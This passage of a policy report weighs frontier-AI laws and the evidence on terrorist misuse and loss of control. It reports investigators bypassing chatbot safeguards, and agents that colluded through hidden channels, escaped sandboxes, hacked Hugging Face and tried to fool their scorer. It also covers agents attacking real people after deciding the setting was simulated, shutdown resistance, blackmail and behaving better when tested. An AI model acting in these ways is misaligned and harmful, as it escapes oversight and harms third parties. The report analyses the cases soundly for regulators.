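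This reply is convincing for chemical and biological weapons. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because the state laws largely leave out attacks that humans direct, and it fails for conventional bombs, which can easily kill more than 50 people. Legislators could address bombs by adding high-yield explosives to the list of weapons. Some lists already include them under the abbreviation CBRNE, which Heath uses for the EU's code, although CSET gives the code's category as CBRN. The change might have less effect than expected, because so much information about explosives is already public and would fall under the exclusion. It would still cover a model that adapted a design to one attacker's materials and target.

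A broader terrorism category fits badly in laws about the most capable models, because much weaker models can write propaganda and governments already have other rules for that. Heath notes that the EU requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official alert. Such rules apply to what people publish, so they do little to stop a chatbot from coaching someone privately. A proposed US law, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require intelligence officials to report to Congress on the problem every year for six years. As Heath points out, it would impose no duties on developers, but it could help Congress decide whether to impose any.

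### Computing power, revenue and spending

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would take less than 12 days. The total includes any later training by the developer.

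Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it is convenient because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check.

The state laws then separate developers by revenue. In California, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Revenue from affiliated companies counts, so a corporation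 cannot avoid the requirement by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford, but it shows little about how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with rich investors can train a powerful model long before it sells anything. New York's original approach dealt with this better. As Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The amendment replaced that figure with California's revenue threshold.

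The FRONTIER Act defines the developers it covers by a combination of revenue and spending, and divides them into two tiers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also be assessed by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

| Law or bill | Training computation | Size of company for the fuller duties |
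|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
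| EU code | Over 10^25 operations | No revenue or spending line |

Over three years, California's revenue threshold would come to $1.5 billion, 30 times the federal bill's lower figure. The FRONTIER Act would therefore cover some young companies that California exempts from its fuller duties, if they spend heavily on AI. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would be in neither tier, even if it were training one of the most capable models in the world. Making the lower tier depend on spending alone would solve this. The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI spending, so a company just below the spending threshold could become subject to the law by testing its models more thoroughly.

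### Small and open-weight models

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 does not solve that problem. Under the law's definition, a foundation model must be trained on broad data and be adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences, to design new ones, would probably fall outside that definition even if its training used far more than 10^26 operations.

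General-purpose models can also be dangerous below the threshold. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train them, and can train a small model on a large model's answers. Letting a finished model reason for longer can also improve its results without adding to its training compute. In SB 53, California's legislators conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. For the time being, they wanted to avoid burdening those companies.

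Covering only the largest models is reasonable if new dangers usually appear in them first, because the law then gives the state an early warning. This approach suits loss of control better than terrorist misuse, because the system most likely to escape its developer's control is probably one of the most capable. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough to help, and making a nerve agent does not get harder each year. Once models below the threshold can give that help, the law will miss some of the models a terrorist could use. Newsom's objection is therefore strongest for misuse.

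Open-weight models make the problem worse. The state laws do not exempt them, since making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a change that may call for a new risk assessment. A large developer that publishes a model above the threshold therefore has the same basic duties as one that keeps its weights private. But the laws leave a gap for capable open models that were trained with less computation than the threshold, or whose developers earn too little to have the fuller duties.

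The people who alter these models are also hard to cover. California defines frontier developers as those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it until it stops refusing dangerous requests uses a tiny fraction of that. A duty to publish a safety framework would not deter such a person anyway, so the original developer's decision to release the weights matters most.

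There are partial remedies. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover risks from any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its smaller models. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) judged that it captured every frontier model at the time. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, which addresses Newsom's objection more directly than any fixed number can. But designation gives companies less warning, and officials have to discover the dangerous capability first.

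### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

Any fixed threshold will go out of date. As chips become cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations, including some whose models are well behind the leading ones. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years but could not lower them.

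Letting the agency relax the rule but not tighten it would reassure small companies. Officials could not extend the law to them without going back to Congress, so investors could be fairly sure that a start-up below the threshold would stay exempt until it grew. Congress would also have less reason to worry that it had handed over too much power.

But a dangerous capability can also come to need less computing power. Suppose one takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year, and better methods halve that amount every year. In two years a developer could produce the same capability with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. This conflicts with the bill's own instruction that the Under Secretary set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms,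 because greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold for computing power.

California's arrangement is slower but can either widen or narrow coverage. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. Lowering the threshold would therefore take a new state law, just as it would take an act of Congress under the FRONTIER Act, but a California agency must at least consider whether to propose one.

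## Judging the evidence that AI helps terrorists

Once a law has defined the harm, a regulator has to judge how much AI adds to the danger. For terrorist misuse, this means measuring the uplift a model gives an attacker and asking whether it leads to more or deadlier attacks. A chatbot might only save a bomb-maker a week of reading, or it might correct a mistake that would have made an attack fail.

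Klempner argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026) that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. If so, even modest help from AI could matter a great deal, because some people already want to do more harm than they know how to do. The argument is weaker for the simplest attacks, such as stabbings, because they take no expertise and a chatbot can add little to them.

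### Dangerous answers and uplift

A dangerous answer from a chatbot shows that the model has the information and that its safeguards failed, but not that it gave the user any uplift. The user might have found the same thing with a search engine or might be unable to act on it, and the answer might be wrong. RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes an exercise in which one team asked a model for more detailed instructions on growing the bacteria that cause plague. The model supplied them, but the organisers found that the same information was a few clicks away online. The exclusion for public information in American laws rests on similar reasoning.

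To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to two similar groups, one with a model and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. If they assign people at random and the groups are large enough, any difference in the results is probably due to the model.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The best-known evidence on terrorist misuse includes no such comparison. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published the results of covert tests on four chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, had requested the tests.

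MeriTalk reported that GAO chose Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT using survey and web traffic data. Investigators randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about causing mass casualties with an explosive device, and two to a scenario about causing economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. They ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the developers. All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators bypassed these safeguards and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

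GAO then checked the results by doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and concluded that the plans were "largely viable". According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot had produced which plan.

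The investigators' results are strong evidence that a determined person could get past the safeguards on the most widely used chatbots within a day. One company pointed out that the chatbots gave harmless answers to about a third of the more than 300 prompts, refused another third, and tried to steer the user towards something safer in the rest. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. Refusals do not stop an attacker who can keep trying until a prompt works.

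Repeated refusals can still protect the public if they lead the company to investigate the user. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that one company suspended a GAO investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

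The plans also had errors. One gave a date that did not match any scheduled event, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO did not test every instruction, and it changed some of its checks for safety reasons. It was assessing whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and it acknowledged that the success of an actual attack would depend on many other factors.

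All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. This result is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than questioning by a live investigator, who would change tactics after each refusal. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO's paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, though a terrorist in the United States can also pay for a subscription.

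OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what came from the investigators and their outside research. The investigators did draw on other sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

Anthropic made the most important objection, which was that GAO had no group working without a model and so could not measure uplift. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the results applied only to one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons between platforms.

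GAO did not give the same scenarios to investigators without access to a model, so nobody knows whether "less than 12 hours" is fast. The same investigators might have needed three days with only a search engine, or ten hours. A regulator who repeats the test should include this comparison. Hassan concluded that a major AI-assisted attack was a matter of "when – not if" unless Congress acted, but the test supports her call for stronger safeguards better than it supports that forecast.

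Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 benchmark comes a little closer to measuring uplift. Researchers graded 2,339 answers from 27 models, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time, but around a third of the answers gave what the graders considered meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search. Two open models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

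Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, regards these results as a lower bound because the researchers asked single questions, whereas a real user could keep asking. This is a fair point about how much a model will reveal, but the graders judged only text, and nobody tested whether people did the same tasks better with the answers than without them.

### Studies of planning and written tasks

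Early controlled studies found little uplift. RAND divided several dozen researchers into small teams and gave them seven weeks to plan a biological attack, with or without AI models from 2023. Experts found major flaws in most of the plans, and the difference in scores between teams with and without AI was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. The highest-scoring team had access to a model, but its chat logs showed that it had based its plan on academic papers. In January 2024, OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

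Models have since become much better at biology. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI outperformed experts without it.

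The sample was small, particularly for the written questions, which ten people answered. But the effect is too large to dismiss. In many cases the models alone outperformed beginners who were using them, so the participants were not getting everything the models could offer. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute tested this capability in a real laboratory.

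The largest of these studies, a paper from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon and found much less uplift. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans, some with an unreleased frontier model and the others with only a search engine. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

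The researchers had defined material uplift in advance. The model had to improve at least one rating by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising one they had already written. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model to resist such requests and strengthened its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a new round of tests.

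The chemical results show most clearly that good answers do not always produce uplift. Experts judged the model's teaching to be at least as good as an expert's in 69 per cent of cases, but participants' plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. Participants may already have been able to find what they needed, or their plans may have improved by too little to meet the strict standard. The model did help people with the operational side of existing chemical plans, but not with the science.

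### Practical skill, materials and delivery

Nobody carried out the plans in Gupta and colleagues' study. An attacker would have to, and much of the knowledge this requires is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down. For example, biologists learn to keep a sample free of contamination, or to recognise unhealthy cells, mainly by practising and watching others.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck. An earlier version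 of the exercise used a model with vision and speech, which repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, all the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

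Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

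The participants' records show that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This may be why the help was limited, since a beginner would struggle to notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial does not rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Both the researchers and the specialists had expected far more to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, the respondents forecast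 that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without. They overestimated both the beginners' success and the uplift from AI, which is a reason to be wary of expert opinion where nobody has run a trial.

The results are also out of date. The trial used models that were current in mid-2025, and both general models and specialised biology tools have improved greatly since. Participants today would be more used to working with AI.

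In other ways the trial made things easier than they would be for a terrorist. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and participants practised separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. They did not have to buy equipment without arousing suspicion, produce anything in large quantities or work out how to spread it. None of these laboratory trials measured whether AI helps with such steps.

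The obstacles vary by weapon. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Biological agents occur in nature and can multiply, and much of the equipment is ordinary. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers to a biological attack, as Romero-Severson and colleagues point out. AI that taught practical skill well would weaken protection against biological attacks more than protection against nuclear ones.

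Experts in fields close to biology may be a greater concern than beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who turned to biology would recognise more of a model's mistakes than an undergraduate would, and would already know how to work in a laboratory. There are fewer such people, but each would be more likely to succeed than a beginner.

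### Developers' own judgements

Developers have to decide before each release whether a model needs stronger safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic bases this decision partly on its own trials. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 notably improved beginners' planning for how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter protections. However, such trials had often involved only eight to ten people.

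Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity makes new weapons hard to develop. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at the lower level but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty. It judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

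These judgements are more worrying than the results of the Active Site trial, but they do not contradict them, because they concern newer models and people with at least some technical background. Anthropic may also be setting a cautious standard because it must decide before the evidence is complete. Regulators should remember that the company is assessing its own products and has reasons both to play down a danger that would delay a release and to advertise how powerful its models are.

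Caution also has drawbacks for legitimate users. Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that, after it changed the safeguards, Fable 5 passed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a less capable model. The earlier safeguards had redirected questions from people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results.

### What terrorists have done with AI

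Propaganda is the easiest terrorist use of AI to observe because terrorists publish it, while operational use is mostly hidden. A June 2025 GNET article described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. It cited a report that Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a faction of Boko Haram, used AI to edit videos and written messages.

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions used AI to get help with weapons, plan operations, keep their activities secret and review missions afterwards. The tools included ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, ADF Magazine reported. Both factions had set up AI units, and former members recalled training sessions with a projector and a large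 screen.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich dates this use to 2023 and argues that many small gains can add up to a more effective organisation. She also says that the Houthis in Yemen used Claude Code, instead of a human engineer, to write guidance software for a rocket. She acknowledges that none of these cases has matched the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. However, some former Boko Haram members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

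Advice from AI does not necessarily give fighters the skill to carry it out. According to The Decoder, ISWAP used AI to work out how fighters could jump over trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. A former commander had told Juelich that trial and error can kill and that AI provides accuracy, but these fighters still had to learn by trial and error.

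Heath thinks AI already makes terrorist groups more effective. The sceptics he disputes call the groups' use of AI experimental and doubt that it meaningfully increases their activities. Juelich's interviews describe jihadist groups setting up units and training for AI. This is good evidence that they are doing more than experimenting, since a group does not usually do this for a tool it has barely tried. The interviews also suggest that researchers who relied on published propaganda underestimated jihadists' other uses of AI.

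The interviews are weaker evidence that AI has made Boko Haram deadlier. Twenty-seven former members cannot represent the whole group, and they may misremember or exaggerate. They can describe how the group used AI and whether they found it useful, but not how its attacks would have gone without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the success of attacks before and after a unit adopted AI, or between units that did and did not use it, accounting for differences in weapons, recruits and the opposing army. Without such a comparison, sceptics can accept all the accounts Juelich collected and still doubt that AI has increased deaths.

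### Inferences about conventional attacks

A regulator can reasonably conclude that terrorists already use ordinary chatbots to prepare conventional attacks, and that people can get past the safeguards. Two very different kinds of evidence support this, GAO's tests of the products and Juelich's interviews with people who had used them. How much chatbots help attackers is unknown. Much of the information they provide is available elsewhere, and many attackers manage without it.

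AI probably helps organised groups more than lone attackers with simple plans. A group can pass on what works and spread the losses from its failures across many members, as ISWAP did with its motorcycles. A lone attacker has fewer chances to learn from a mistake, but may also have nobody to ask, so a chatbot could replace an accomplice who might have talked to the police. None of the studies so far has tested that possibility.

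This evidence is enough to justify measures that burden honest users little, such as investigating accounts that repeatedly ask for help with bombs and sharing what companies learn about terrorists' methods. It does not show that chatbots have already caused a rise in terrorism. Boko Haram began using AI in 2023, with models far weaker than today's, so rules that apply only above a computing-power threshold can exempt models that terrorists use.

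### Inferences about CBRN attacks

Experiments provide better evidence that AI helps with CBRN weapons than with conventional attacks, but Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because a regulator who waited for a successful attack would be too late to prevent it.

The biology experiments indicate that by mid-2025, models greatly improved what beginners could write but improved their laboratory work only modestly, if at all. Regulators should therefore not tell the public that anyone with a chatbot can make a virus. Companies should not treat the Active Site result as evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe, especially if people with scientific training will use it. Anthropic's classification of its recent models is a good reason to keep biological and chemical safeguards on the most capable models, although outsiders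 need to check the classification.

Regulators should also assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks separately. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological weapons and none for the other three, so a developer that tested only biology, as many early studies did, would have missed it. For nuclear weapons, controls on materials will probably matter more than any information a chatbot provides.

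The most useful new evidence would come from laboratory trials with current models and participants who already have some training. Such trials also need to produce results quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before Active Site's eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and its results did not appear until the following February.

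## Judging the evidence that AI systems escape control

Evidence on loss of control comes mostly from tests and accidents at AI companies and institutes, because the disaster regulators fear has not happened. Regulators can judge the risk more easily if they ask separately whether a system would pursue an aim its operators did not intend, whether it could act on that aim, whether it could get past the people and software overseeing it, and whether it would go on to cause enormous harm. Evidence on one of these questions may be little help in answering another. For example, if a model breaks out of a sandbox when researchers tell it to, they learn that it can escape but not whether it would try unprompted.

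By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue unintended aims, can act on them and can go unnoticed for days. The evidence that they could cause a catastrophe is still indirect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. The break-in happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

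The two detailed accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible, including 198 that OpenAI found no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. On 8 July a few discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service that supplied them with software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

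Agents also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the same service. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials on a public page and shared them with the others. The next day agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part, and eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* put the total at roughly 17,600 hostile actions. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

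The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. They had worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaws named in their tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never set up a check on how the data was obtained, and the agents could have passed by submitting it.

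OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face softened its early statements about answer keys. On either account, the agents were trying to pass by means their instructions ruled out. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

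### What OpenAI missed and what the agents damaged

OpenAI had several warnings. In May one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and to another such board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were communicating again the next day. When testing resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

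Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and announced three days later that an unknown intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents attacking its computers. The agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier.

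The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts at other services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a group of research machines and may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet.

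OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face saw no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, according to Agentpedia. One agent altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a released product. The damage was limited, but it prompted bills in Congress and a lawsuit from California.

Outsiders know this much because OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days. They took no payment beyond free use of its models. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, and they had no access to the research model itself. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had misled them. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief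 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that the law should compel access after serious incidents, as it does for American transport accidents.

### A warning, or poor security

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Nobody had told the AI agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A more capable model that behaved the same way might do far more damage if it were connected to something more important than a website for datasets.

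The other reading is that OpenAI told its models to hack, removed their safeguards against hacking and then failed to contain the models. On this view, the agents got out because of flawed software, exposed passwords and staff who did not act on alerts, all of which are familiar from attacks by human hackers. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* argues that people should ask whether the containment was strong enough for the abilities under test, not whether the agent was "self-aware". OpenAI also called the circumstances rare. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

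The security reading explains well how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they tried to get out. OpenAI had directed them to attack particular programs in a particular way, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) the company itself described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

The findings of OpenAI's review of the research model's training are more troubling than the break-in. During training, agents sometimes cheated or broke into parts of their environment to finish a task, and the training process rewarded them for completing it. Such probing became more common during one training run. Better sandboxes would not have corrected this, so a regulator who treated the incident only as a security failure would miss one of its causes.

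Other incidents that summer vary in what they show. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* explains that in two sets of tests run by the evaluation company Irregular, someone had mistakenly left the agents connected to the internet. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, OpenAI maintained that its model mistook a real website for part of the simulation. If so, the model was following its instructions but on a real site, and the incident is poor evidence that it had an unintended aim.

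### Do tests predict real behaviour?

Sceptics object that most of the evidence comes from artificial conditions. Researchers remove a model's safeguards, give it a strange task and report the worst thing it does. The model may also treat the situation as an exercise, in which case its conduct would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could examine this objection after an accident in its own tests. In late July 2026 it found nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs, seventeen by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer spotted and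 rejected the code, and AISI (2026) found that nobody was harmed. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent went back and forth in its reasoning about whether the setting was real, and it carried on after concluding at one point that the consequences were "genuine".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall when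 the researchers added statements that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. These results answer much of the objection, because a belief that nothing is real cannot excuse the conduct if the model reaches that belief regardless of the evidence.

Experiments on shutdown are easier to dispute. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program to finish the problems, in some versions up to 97 per cent of the time, despite instructions not to interfere. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions conflicted, because the models also had orders to complete the problems. The models they tested stopped resisting once told plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority. Schlatter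 and colleagues later found some resistance even with clearer instructions, but the rate depended heavily on the wording. The experiments are good evidence that a model may put finishing a task above an order to stop, but weak evidence that it has any general drive to survive.

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace them. Many threatened to reveal the executive's affair. Anthropic had deliberately removed most of the less harmful options, so the results show what a model can do when it has few alternatives, not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Even so, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test.

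That result suggests that a model may behave better when it detects a test, which is a problem for all such tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. Models newer than Mythos 5 did better in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. Artificial conditions can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

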